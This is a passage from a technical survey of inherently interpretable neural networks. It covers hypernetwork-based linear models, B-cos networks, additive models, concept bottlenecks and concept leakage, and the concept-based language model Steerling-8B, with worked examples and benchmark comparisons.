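The margin formula requires neurons that switch sharply. Many language models use smooth activation functions, so they have no exactly linear regions. For a smooth network, a limit on how fast the slopes change must replace the margin, as in the bound L · r² / 2 from the section on SENN.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) uses "locally linear" in a narrower sense. Golden freezes the nonlinear parts of a language model at their values for one text. This leaves a linear calculation that reproduces the output with a relative error of about one in a million, but only for that exact text. For example, the activation function Swish multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = 2 the factor is 0.88, and freezing it gives the correct output of 1.76. But the true slope there is 1.09, so the frozen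 factor underestimates the effect of a small increase in x.

Post hoc methods can smooth an explanation without changing the network. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) softens the network's on/off switches only while calculating the explanation, which makes the scores more stable. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a setting that controls how strongly irregular gradients affect the scores. Neither method moves the boundaries of the network's linear regions, so a steadier explanation doesn't mean the network is linear over a wider area.

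## Can the architecture alone produce the explanation?

The penalties in SENN, ExpO and ROLL slow training, and their weights need tuning. Other designs use little or no such penalty. They compute a list of scores and add them up to produce the prediction, so the explanation accounts for the output by construction. Whether the scores also predict how the output changes when a feature changes depends on the design.

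### A new linear model for every input

The network that Hammer and colleagues penalised is a version of the interpretable mesomorphic network (IMN). Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, borrowed the word "mesomorphic" from chemistry, where it describes matter in an intermediate phase such as a liquid crystal. Their model is both deep and linear. Its deep part is a hypernetwork, a neural network whose outputs serve as the weights of another model. For n features, it returns n coefficients and an offset:

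f(x) = w₀(x) + w₁(x)x₁ + … + wₙ(x)xₙ

One forward pass produces the linear model, and a multiplication and a sum produce the prediction. A classifier needs a separate list for each class. It computes one sum per class and then converts the sums into probabilities, so the coefficients explain the sums rather than the probabilities. Training minimises

total loss = prediction error + λ · (|w₀(x)| + |w₁(x)| + … + |wₙ(x)|)

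The last term is an L1 penalty. No term in the loss compares the coefficients with the slopes, so training doesn't require differentiating a gradient.

Kadra and colleagues tested IMN on 35 classification datasets with between 690 and 539,383 rows. It did significantly better than logistic regression and single decision trees, and its results did not differ significantly from those of CatBoost or of an ordinary network with the same architecture. On the Higgs boson data, with default settings, IMN had an AUC of 0.823, compared with 0.825 for the ordinary network and 0.683 for logistic regression. On the Adult census data, IMN took 0.02 seconds to explain its predictions, while SHAP took 565 seconds to explain those of the ordinary network.

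For the explanations themselves, Kadra and colleagues used artificial data. In the table, faithfulness is the correlation between the scores and the effects of removing features, so higher is better. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that the scores imply and the actual change, so lower is better:

| Data and measure | LIME | KernelSHAP | IMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, faithfulness | 0.882 | 0.981 | 0.987 |
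| Curved, faithfulness | 0.796 | 0.970 | 0.621 |
| Step-like, faithfulness | 0.929 | 0.990 | 0.841 |
| Linear, infidelity | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Curved, infidelity | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Step-like, infidelity | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.008 |

Across five measures and three datasets, IMN and KernelSHAP each came first or tied for first seven times, which Kadra and colleagues take as evidence that IMN is competitive. But five of IMN's seven wins came on the linear data, where a neural network is unnecessary. On the other two datasets, it won only on infidelity. LIME and KernelSHAP also explained a different network from IMN, so the results compare networks as well as explanations.

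### What the sparsity term rewards

Hammer and colleagues say the L1 penalty makes IMN's coefficients worse. They take the linear function x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (2, 4), where the output is 14. The true coefficients are (1, 3), but (7, 0) also gives 14. The absolute values add up to 4 for the true coefficients and 7 for the false ones, so the L1 penalty would discourage this error. However, it would favor (0, 3.5), which also gives 14 and whose absolute values add up to 3.5.

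For any single input, the penalty is lowest when the whole output comes from the feature with the largest absolute value. The offset acts as a feature that always equals 1, so if every real feature lies between −1 and 1, the penalty is lowest when the whole prediction comes from the offset. This is common with standardised features, because about two-thirds of the values of a bell-shaped feature lie in that range. Hammer and colleagues found both coefficients close to zero at a test point of roughly (−0.10, −0.33), where collapse into the offset would minimise the penalty.

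IMN can also have thousands of coefficients. *ECG-IMN* (2026) applies the design to 12-lead heart recordings. With 1,000 samples per lead, each recording gets 12,000 coefficients, each for a voltage at one instant rather than a feature such as the patient's age. Kadra and colleagues' image version reached 87.5% accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, compared with 88.8% for the ordinary network, a difference within the margin of error.

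### Coefficients that look like the image

People can make sense of thousands of pixel coefficients only by viewing them as a picture, which usually looks like noise for ordinary networks. B-cos networks change the layers so that the picture resembles the object. *B-cos Networks* (2022) introduced the design, and *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended it to most common image architectures.

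An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the results. A B-cos unit multiplies that sum by an extra factor:

B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ · x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B − 1)

Here ŵ is the list of weights scaled to length 1, and cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. B is a fixed number, usually 2, and with B = 1 the unit is linear. Take the input (3, 4), which has length 5. A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction, so its cosine is 1 and its output is 5. A unit with weights (1, 0) has a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so for B = 2 its output is 1.8.

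A unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only if the weights and the input line up. Training rewards a large output for the correct class, so it turns the weights towards patterns typical of that class. A larger B shrinks the output more when the weights and the input are misaligned. On CIFAR-10, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 made the explanations clearer but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%.

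For a given input, the cosine factor is just a number. The unit with weights (1, 0) therefore acts like a linear unit with coefficients (0.6, 0), and 0.6 · 3 + 0 · 4 = 1.8. Every layer becomes a table of such coefficients, and multiplying the tables together gives one linear map from the pixels to the class scores:

f(x) = W(x) · x

The sum is exact only if the layers have no biases, the constants that ordinary units add to their weighted sums. Böhle and colleagues remove them from the normalisation layers too. Attention layers, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of an image, already have the required form. But vision transformers also add a code for each patch's position, which the pixel contributions don't include, so the sum is incomplete for these models.

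On ImageNet, the B-cos versions of most convolutional networks were slightly less accurate than the standard versions, with eleven scoring 0.2 to 2.0 percentage points lower. When Böhle and colleagues trained the standard networks without biases as well, the B-cos versions scored higher in nine of the eleven cases, so much of the loss may come from removing the biases. Some other architectures lost more, including a small ConvNeXt (5.0 points) and the smallest vision transformer (10.3 points).

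To test the explanations, Böhle and colleagues put nine images of different classes into a 3 × 3 grid and measured how much of the positive contribution to each class fell on the image of that class. For a B-cos ResNet-50, the average was 90.2%. Integrated Gradients reached 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on a standard ResNet-50, and chance would give 11%. The built-in contributions also beat LIME and every other post hoc method in the comparison. The test assumes that a network should ignore the other eight images, so a faithful explanation scores lower if the network uses them.

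### Converting a trained network

Training a large image network from scratch is expensive. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, start from existing weights instead. They first rewrite the network, without altering any output, as a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases. Then they set B to 2, delete the biases and continue training to recover the lost accuracy. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent:

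| Network | Standard | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50, stronger weights | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| Smallest vision transformer | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| Largest vision transformer | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 |

On average, the converted networks were 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and they reached those networks' accuracy about five times faster. The additional training may explain why some converted networks beat the standard ones, but the strongest standard network lost 3.6 points when converted.

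Deleting the biases raised the share of positive contribution that a ResNet-18 put in the right part of the grid from 47.2% to 87.6%, at practically the same accuracy. Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and kept most of its ability to classify images without task-specific training. As with ExpO, though, the explanations describe only the new network.

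### One curve per feature

A B-cos unit responds to all its inputs together, so the coefficient of one pixel depends on the others. An additive network rules this out. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, give each feature its own small network and add up the outputs:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A user can plot each fᵢ as a curve. After training, the developers subtract each curve's average over the training data from the curve and add that average to β. A positive value then means that the feature raises the prediction above the average. The model consists only of these curves and β, so the plots describe it completely.

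Real curves can have sharp jumps, which ordinary ReLU networks tend to smooth over. To fit these jumps, Agarwal and colleagues propose a unit that multiplies its input by eʷ instead of w. With w = 4 the multiplier is about 55, so a modest weight can produce a very steep slope. They also train several networks and plot all their curves together, which shows where the networks disagree.

However, an additive network can't model interactions between features. Suppose one learns the area of rectangles whose sides are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 5. Its best approximation is 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 6.25. At (2, 3) this gives 6.25, close to the true area of 6, but at (5, 5) it gives 18.75 instead of 25, and at (0, 0) it gives −6.25 instead of 0.

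On real data, the accuracy lost by using an additive network varied. For California house prices, the typical error was 0.562 for the additive network, 0.492 for an unrestricted network and 0.728 for linear regression. For deaths in intensive care, the AUC was 0.830 for the additive network and 0.832 for the unrestricted one, so interactions between features seem to have added little to those predictions.

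Additive networks did much worse in Kadra and colleagues' benchmark. With default settings, logistic regression had a higher AUC on 20 of the 21 datasets that have results for both, and on one of them it scored 0.974 to the additive network's 0.558. An additive network can represent logistic regression exactly by making every curve a straight line, so such a large gap suggests poor training rather than the ban on interactions. The benchmark therefore probably overstates IMN's lead over additive networks.

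Leaving out interactions can also help. *CoxSE* (2024) compares designs with and without interactions in survival analysis, which models the time until an event such as death. A model based on SENN matched the accuracy of its unrestricted counterpart. The additive models were less flexible but more robust to features that contained only noise.

### Shapley values inside the network

In an additive network, each feature's Shapley value is the height of its curve relative to the baseline. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) introduces ShapNets, which allow some interaction between features while keeping exact Shapley values. A ShapNet consists of modules that each use a few features, usually two to four. Each module runs a small inner network on every combination of present and absent features, replacing absent features with fixed reference values, and outputs the Shapley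 values.

The shallow version of the network adds up the scores from many modules, each of which takes a pair of features. A feature's Shapley value for a sum is the sum of its Shapley values for each term, so adding the modules' Shapley values gives exact values for the whole network. Thirty features form 435 pairs, far fewer than the billion subsets that the general formula requires. But a network of pairs can't compute the volume of a box, because volume depends on length, width and height together.

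The deep version feeds the scores from one layer of modules into the next, which allows interactions among more features. Its final scores still add up to the output, but they are no longer exact Shapley values. On the Yeast dataset, which has eight features, their average error was 0.050, while KernelSHAP with only 77 samples had an error of 0.015 on the same network. A user who wants accurate Shapley values for the deep version would do better to run a post hoc explainer on it.

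Wang and colleagues report that ShapNets need about four times the computation of an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters. On breast cancer data, the deep version was 95.9% accurate, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary network with similar computation. On CIFAR-10, the deep version reached 82.1%, above the 80.0% of a comparable convolutional network but far below the 99.7% of the best models at the time. Because the scores are part of the network, training can also shape them directly. An L1 penalty on the scores raised their sparsity on the breast cancer data from 0.21 to 0.84 without reducing accuracy.

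### A separate set of features for the explanation

A satellite photograph may help to predict poverty, but its pixels make poor explanations. Contextual explanation networks (CENs) use one set of inputs, x, to choose a linear model and apply the model to a second set, z, that people can understand. In *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018) write the coefficients as

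w(x) = α₁(x)W₁ + α₂(x)W₂ + … + αₖ(x)Wₖ

The network learns a dictionary in which each entry W is a complete list of coefficients. The shares α are never negative and add up to 1, and the offset is a mixture of the same kind. A user can read the whole dictionary, which isn't possible with IMN because it can produce an unlimited number of linear models.

For 642 clusters of households in Uganda, x was a set of satellite images and z held 65 survey answers, such as the reliability of the water source. The dictionary could hold 32 models, but the network nearly always used one of two, the first mostly in urban areas and the second mostly in rural ones. It classified 81.5% of clusters correctly, compared with 75.7% for logistic regression on the survey answers. On MNIST, its error was 0.76% with pixels as z, compared with 0.75% for an ordinary network. On film reviews, it cut the error from 13.2%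 to 6.9%, but that gain looks inflated because similar ordinary networks had already reached 8.1%.

To compare CENs with LIME when z is poor, Al-Shedivat and colleagues added noise to the explanatory features for the digits and film reviews, and in another experiment deleted a random part of them. The ordinary networks used only x, so their predictions stayed the same. LIME found linear models in z that reproduced those predictions almost perfectly, even when z was very noisy. The CENs' predictions got worse as the quality of z fell.

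LIME's close fit here is misleading, because a user would conclude that the noisy features explain the decision. In a CEN, the prediction has to pass through z, the features that people understand, so a developer would notice useless features from the drop in accuracy. But when those features are incomplete, as survey answers often are, the same constraint makes the CEN less accurate than a network using x alone could be.

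### What an exact sum leaves open

Ji and colleagues warn that a separate structure for contributions doesn't make the contributions meaningful. An experiment in *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) supports this. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained image classifiers that multiply each pixel by a coefficient and add up the results, using artificial pictures in which they knew the relevant pixels. When a simple layer produced the coefficients, the classifier was accurate, but its coefficients picked out the relevant pixels hardly better than chance. Layers that preserve the picture's spatial layout gave much better coefficients with the same kind of loss. Both designs used the same form of sum, so the quality of the explanation depended on the part of the network that computes the coefficients.

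Even an ordinary network can count as self-explaining if we judge only its form. *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) proves that a standard convolutional classifier with average pooling already compares each image with a prototype, or typical example, of each class. On MNIST, however, those prototypes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 with images of their own class. Replacing them with class centres raised the average to 0.88.

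B-cos networks can also satisfy the exact sum in an unhelpful way. Some of them, including a ResNet-18, used the border of the image in place of the missing biases. The border contributed strongly to every class, and the object then counted against the wrong classes. The contributions were correct, but they highlighted the border. Böhle and colleagues fixed this by changing the training targets so that the network no longer had to push the scores of the wrong classes far below zero.

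An exact sum is also a poor guide to how the output changes with a feature when the coefficients depend on that feature. Kadra and colleagues justify IMN's contributions as the drop in output when a feature becomes zero, but their derivation holds the other coefficients fixed, as the removal test for SENN did.

The IMN paper tests how well each point's linear model works on neighbouring points. IMN was trained on two interlocking half-moons of points and classified every point correctly. Each point's linear model was then applied to that point's nearest neighbours, with equal numbers from each class. The model was right 84% of the time with ten neighbours and 77% with 200. Guessing would give 50%, so the models do carry over to some extent, but they make errors even on close neighbours.

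In a B-cos network, a feature's coefficient can fail to show whether the output will rise or fall when that feature changes. The unit with weights (1, 0) gives the second feature a coefficient of 0 at (3, 4), but raising that feature from 4 to 5 turns the input further away from the weights, and the output falls from 1.8 to 1.54. The true slopes at (3, 4) are 0.98 and −0.29. Both these slopes and the coefficients (0.6, 0) add up to 1.8 when multiplied by the features, so an exact sum isn't enough to tell them apart. In ordinary ReLU networks, the coefficients are the true slopes, but biases usually leave part of the output unexplained. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the B-cos design to graphs, also notes that the weights of ReLU networks generally don't align with the input.

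Additive networks do better on this point than the other designs. If a bank's additive model has a curve for income, the difference between two points on the curve is the exact effect of moving from one income to the other, regardless of the size of the change or the applicant's other features. A single contribution isn't enough to determine that effect, as model B showed, and the exact Shapley values from a shallow ShapNet aren't enough either.

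A CEN can also be used to calculate exactly how changing a feature in z would affect the prediction, provided that x and z are separate. Editing a survey answer doesn't alter the satellite images, so the coefficients stay the same and the score before conversion to a probability changes by that answer's coefficient times the size of the edit. This doesn't work for MNIST, where z is a reduced version of the same picture and can't be changed independently of x.

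These explanations don't tell a refused applicant which change to make. *HyConEx* (2025) points out that neither IMN nor additive networks supply counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would receive a different decision. It uses a hypernetwork to produce them along with the classification.

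## Does the method extend to learned concepts and language models?

The poverty model in the previous section could explain its predictions through survey answers because somebody had already collected them. Photographs and texts rarely come with a second set of features. Without one, the explanation has to use pixels or words, unless the network computes more meaningful features from them.

Pixel coefficients can be unhelpful even when they are correct. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that they tend to be noisy, react to invisible artefacts, and can change when every pixel shifts by the same amount. A doctor looking at a possible tumour considers how rugged, irregular or elongated the tissue is, and no single pixel has any of these properties. Scores for a language model's tokens (words or pieces of words) have a similar problem, because the same token can mean different things in different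 sentences. A high score for "bank" doesn't show whether the model treated it as a lender or a riverside.

### Concepts that the network finds itself

A SENN can attach its coefficients to learned concepts instead of features. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want these concepts to preserve the relevant information in the input and to have meanings that people recognise. They also want only a few non-overlapping concepts to describe each input.

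They train the concept encoder as part of an autoencoder, with a decoder that rebuilds the input, so that the concepts preserve information. They also encourage sparsity, which keeps the description short by making most concepts close to zero for any one input. No part of the loss deals with meaning. After training, they find the few training examples with the highest value for each concept and show them to the user in place of a name.

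Two handwritten digits illustrate this. Concept 3, whose typical examples were mostly 7s with a diagonal stroke, counted strongly towards the predicted class for both digits. Concept 4, whose examples were mostly stylised 2s, mattered for the second digit and counted against the prediction for the first. This explanation is much shorter than a map of 784 pixel scores, but the user has to guess what each concept's examples have in common.

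Learned concepts can be sparse and still allow the input to be reconstructed, yet be hard to understand. For example, a decoder can rebuild a rectangle from its width and height, or from their sum and difference. If most rectangles in the data are nearly square, the difference is usually close to zero, so sparsity favours the sum and difference, although most people would find width and height easier to understand. Learned concepts can also be unstable, as in the altered 9 whose concept values resembled those of a 2.

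### Concepts with names

In a concept bottleneck model, developers choose the concepts in advance and label the training examples with them. One network predicts the concepts from the input, and a second function, often linear, predicts the outcome from the concepts alone. Training uses one loss for the concepts and another for the outcome.

For bird photographs, the concepts might include "hooked beak" and "red wings". If the second stage is linear and the coefficient for "hooked beak" is 2, raising that concept by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score in every photograph. The model is then exactly linear in its concepts, so it doesn't require the gradient penalty that SENN uses. All the nonlinearity is in the first network, so the coefficient predicts the effect of editing a concept but not of changing a pixel.

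The bottleneck can reduce accuracy by discarding information that the chosen concepts don't cover, as Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of interpretable language models. The loss is severe for text. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with 623 concepts on simple stories. The pure bottleneck model had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary one. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is.

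Labels are also expensive, so developers often get them from another model. Barbiero and colleagues tested this kind of labeling by giving three vision-language models copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red. The models often ranked the copies wrongly and disagreed with each other, and two of them could change their answer when two images swapped places. For the model with the most errors, they then matched each image's internal representation to a series of reference images already sorted by redness. This gave a perfect ranking without any retraining, so the model's representations contained the information but its answers didn't reflect it properly.

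### A correct score with a misleading label

Even an accurate concept can carry information beyond its label, a problem known as concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender.

Suppose a model scores job applications, and the concept "sports" has a coefficient of 2. A man and a woman with otherwise identical applications both captain a football team, so the correct value of the concept is 1 for both. But gender helped to predict past hiring decisions, so training has pushed the value to 0.9 for the man and 0.6 for the woman. The concept therefore contributes 1.8 to his score and 1.2 to hers. Both contributions are numerically right, because setting the concept to zero would lower the scores by exactly those amounts. But a recruiter who reads "sports: 1.8" and "sports: 1.2" would think the man had the stronger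 sporting record, when the difference of 0.6 is due to gender.

Testing individual words can reveal an effect that the concept label hides. If the recruiter changes "she" to "he" in the woman's application and runs the model again, the score rises by 0.6. LIME might also detect the effect if its components are words.

Leakage often goes unnoticed because it doesn't reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", because the name helps it recognise men. To test for leakage, the paper takes the concepts that should be least relevant to the outcome and trains one simple classifier on their true values and another on the model's predicted values. If the second classifier does better, the predicted values must contain extra information.

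*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by comparing the whole model's accuracy with that of the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. If that predictor could reach 80% accuracy and the model reaches 86%, the leakage is 6 percentage points. But a model that also makes ordinary mistakes can leak without exceeding the predictor's accuracy.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two other measures for four designs. The first is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the outcome than its true value does. The second is how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other. Both are zero for a model without leakage:

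| Design | Extra information about the outcome | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, which leaves more room for hidden information. The energy-based model looks best, but its low leakage doesn't mean that its concepts explain its predictions. It predicts the outcome from the image rather than from its concepts, so training puts little pressure on the concepts to carry hidden information. The figures also come from a single training run per design.

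One remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1. In the hiring example, 0.9 and 0.6 both become 1, so the applicants get the same score. Rounding would make things worse if the values were 0.55 and 0.45, because the man would get the full 2 points and the woman none. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls rounding an ad hoc limit on information. A more systematic approach is an information bottleneck, which rewards a representation for preserving information about the concept and penalises it for carrying other information.

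Developers can also train the concept network separately, so that the outcome never influences the concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* restricts which concepts may affect which outcomes. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes another proposal, which is to add unlabelled concepts, on the theory that information leaks into the labelled ones because the model has no other way to pass it on. This can protect the labelled concepts from leakage, but part of the prediction then depends on concepts without names. Steerling-8B uses this approach on a large scale.

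### How Steerling-8B splits a score

Barbiero and colleagues describe Steerling-8B as the largest concept-based model available. Guide Labs released it in February 2026, and the company's *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents it as the first language model that lets users trace every token to the prompt, to understandable concepts and to training data. Most of the evidence comes from a technical report by Madsen and colleagues, published by Guide Labs. The last author, Julius Adebayo, is the company's chief executive, and his essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) presents building such models as the company's business. The authors therefore have a commercial interest in the results.

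To get concepts from the training text, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. Guide Labs then grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, merged near-duplicates and had the language model name the remaining groups. This left 33,732 named concepts, which another network assigned to passages throughout the training text.

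To choose a token, an ordinary language model computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. It then multiplies h by a list of weights W for each possible token and adds up the results to get that token's score. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each concept has a fixed vector of the same length as h and an activation between 0 and 1. The named part is the sum of all the named concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its activation. The model also has about 101,000 unnamed concepts, which it learns without labels, and the residual is whatever remains. Since the score is linear in h, it splits in the same way, and the contribution of concept i is

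activationᵢ · (vectorᵢ · W)

For example, a token's score of 10 might consist of 3 from named concepts, 5 from unnamed ones and 2 from the residual. These parts would add up to the score even if the concept vectors were random, because the residual makes up any difference. Whether the split is informative therefore depends on training.

The loss has four terms. The first is the usual error in predicting tokens. The second compares the named concepts with the labels. Because the labels apply to whole passages rather than single tokens, the model combines a concept's activations across the passage into the probability that the concept appears at least once. For three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this is 1 − 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.928. The third term trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the correct named concepts leave out of h. The fourth penalises correlation between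 the named and unnamed parts. Training also randomly drops parts of the residual, which discourages the model from relying on it.

None of these terms would necessarily remove gender from "sports". The fourth term compares named concepts with unnamed ones, so it doesn't check whether a named concept contains something its label omits. Guide Labs also protects against leakage by using the correct labels in place of the predicted activations to compute the model's output at the start of training, so extra information in the predictions can't improve the output. But this substitution becomes less frequent and stops by the end of the second training stage, because no correct labels are available when people use the model.

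### Five conditions for an inherent explanation

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet five conditions. Two are their requirements for faithfulness: agreement (the scores predict the effect of a stated kind of change) and validity (training covered such changes). The other three are:

- Nativeness: the quantities that receive scores are part of the computation that produces the output.
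- Interpretation: the description of each quantity is accurate.
- Coverage: these quantities account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the developer reports the rest.

The leaking "sports" concept can meet the agreement, validity and nativeness conditions but fails on interpretation. LIME and SHAP fail on nativeness because their linear models play no part in the original prediction.

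Steerling-8B meets the agreement condition exactly for one kind of change. If a user sets a concept's activation to zero in the final layer and changes nothing else, the token's score falls by exactly that concept's contribution. This doesn't hold when the user changes a word in the prompt, since that can alter all the activations and the residual.

It doesn't hold for Guide Labs' steering method either. To make the model write about a concept, the method adds the concept's vector to the hidden state in several earlier layers, and the split can't predict how the later layers will respond. After the first stage of training, roughly a third of concepts never activated, however strongly the researchers added their vectors. Guide Labs then trained the model specifically to respond to the vectors, which raised steering's score from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines relevance and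 fluency. Before this extra training, naming the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16.

To measure coverage, Madsen and colleagues add the absolute values of the three parts and calculate the share that comes from concepts. In the example with parts of 3, 5 and 2, that share is 8/10 = 0.8. The actual average is 0.876 for the base model and 0.893 after further training to follow instructions. These figures count named and unnamed concepts together, so they are only upper limits on the share from named concepts, which is 0.3 in the example. A high total is also less impressive because the third loss term trains the unnamed concepts to absorb whatever the named ones miss.

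Removing the residual would raise the concept share to 1, but Guide Labs kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

### Making a missing word familiar

The validity condition matters most for scores on words. An ordinary language model may never have been trained on text with gaps, so when a test removes a word, much of the drop in the output could come from the model's response to the gap itself.

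Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, a special mask token replaces a random share of the text, from almost none to almost all, and the model learns to fill the gaps. Text with masks in place of missing words therefore resembles what the model was trained on. Guide Labs continued to mask the user's words as well as the model's answers when it trained the model to follow instructions, so that this would remain true of prompts.

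For its word scores, however, Steerling-8B uses Integrated Gradients, with the mask as the baseline. Training covered only the two ends of the path from the mask's vector to the word's vector, not blends such as 40% mask and 60% word, although Madsen and colleagues say it covered the states along the path. Masking a word completely and running the model again is a safer test.

Mask training would also help SHAP. A SHAP user could replace absent words with masks, and even the smallest subsets would be reasonably similar to the training texts, some of which had very few words left.

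### The price at different scales

Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. The experiments covered a thousandfold range of computing power. The concept layer accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but 4% in Steerling-8B, because the list of named concepts stays the same while the rest of the model grows.

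Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer adds a small, fixed offset to the loss for each type of model, not a penalty that grows with scale. In their fits, the best achievable loss of the autoregressive models is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the concept models' loss would therefore improve by about 7% relative to that of the models without concepts. But they suspect that the smallest concept models did unusually badly because the concept layer took up most of their parameters, which would make the later improvement look steeper. The results are good evidence against a rapidly growing penalty within the tested range, but they can't establish the exact size of the penalty for much larger models. Extrapolating to Steerling-8B gave a predicted loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was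 2.72.

Their four measures of interpretability also improved with scale: the errors in predicting concepts, the overlap between named and unnamed parts, the concept share, and how well each concept's vector matched its label. Instruction training later reversed one of these gains, raising the overlap measure from 1.55 to 2.86.

On seven standard benchmarks, the base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 57.8%. Steerling-8B's average was about 10% lower in relative terms. It beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) but scored well below OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

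None of these comparisons isolates how much the concept layer reduces performance, because the other models differ in their training data and design as well as their computing budgets. A version of Steerling-8B with the same training but no concept layer would be a better comparison.

### Do people agree with the names?

Guide Labs tested whether its automatically generated concept names make sense to people. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only a list of words that were unusually common in passages labelled with that concept. They named the list themselves and rated how coherent it was. They recognised a clear concept in 55% of cases and rated 27% borderline and 17% incoherent.

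In a second round, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 and the human ones 3.50. Names taken from similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them, so the annotators weren't just giving every plausible name a high rating.

This is decent evidence that the automatic names are as good as human ones for the same words. But it tests the labels on the text, not what the model's activations contain. The words for "sports" could be "coach", "league" and "goal", and everyone could agree on the name, even if the concept's activation were higher for passages about men. The measure of how well a concept's vector matches its label, which averaged 3.77 out of 5 for the base model, has the same limitation, because a language model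 judges only whether the tokens that the concept promotes most fit its name. A better test for leakage would change the gender in otherwise identical passages and check whether the activation stays the same.

### Tests by other researchers

Barbiero and colleagues studied the part of Steerling-8B's predictions that comes from named concepts. About 500 of these concepts, or 1.5% of the total, accounted for nearly all of that part's sensitivity to the input. The calculation excluded unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much the named ones contribute to the full prediction. Five hundred concepts are also too many for a person to read. Keeping only the 16 most active made the list manageable but worsened the predictions.

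The same researchers built a small model on Steerling's principles and compared it with three other concept-based language models. Its perplexity was close to that of an ordinary model, but changing its concepts had the weakest average effect on the next token. However, switching a whole group of related concepts off and on produced the sharpest contrast in the probability of the related words. The comparison is uneven, because the researchers added concept vectors to early layers in the Steerling-like model but changed the activations directly in the others. They also propose a rival design, whose concepts had a stronger average effect. The two teams are not entirely separate, since Madsen and colleagues thank Barbiero for feedback on their manuscript.

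*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) used Steerling-8B to study 45 medical prompts. When the prompts included added examples that encouraged the model to recommend action, its answers became more overconfident. The concepts whose contributions changed most were about procedures and general reasoning, not medicine. A list of words from the prompt probably wouldn't have shown this. The experiment shows how researchers might use concept scores, but it doesn't test whether the scores or their labels are right.

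### LIME and SHAP on language models

LIME and SHAP can explain a language model's output by removing parts of the prompt, but a long prompt has so many parts that computing exact SHAP values is infeasible, according to *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025).

Practical versions of SHAP test only a sample of the possible feature combinations. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) applies SHAP to language models that classify rows of financial data, such as companies at risk of bankruptcy. Its explainer puts the features in a random order, adds them one at a time, and then removes them one at a time, which takes 41 steps for 20 features. The study used four random orders and five background examples, so explaining one prediction takes 41 · 4 · 5 = 820 runs of the language model. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, with four orders and a single mask as the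 background, would need 2,001 · 4 = 8,004 runs.

Steerling-8B computes its concept contributions in the same run as its prediction. Its word scores need extra runs, and the number of runs depends on how many points Integrated Gradients uses along its path, not on the length of the prompt. By contrast, masking each token in turn would take 1,001 runs for a 1,000-token prompt.

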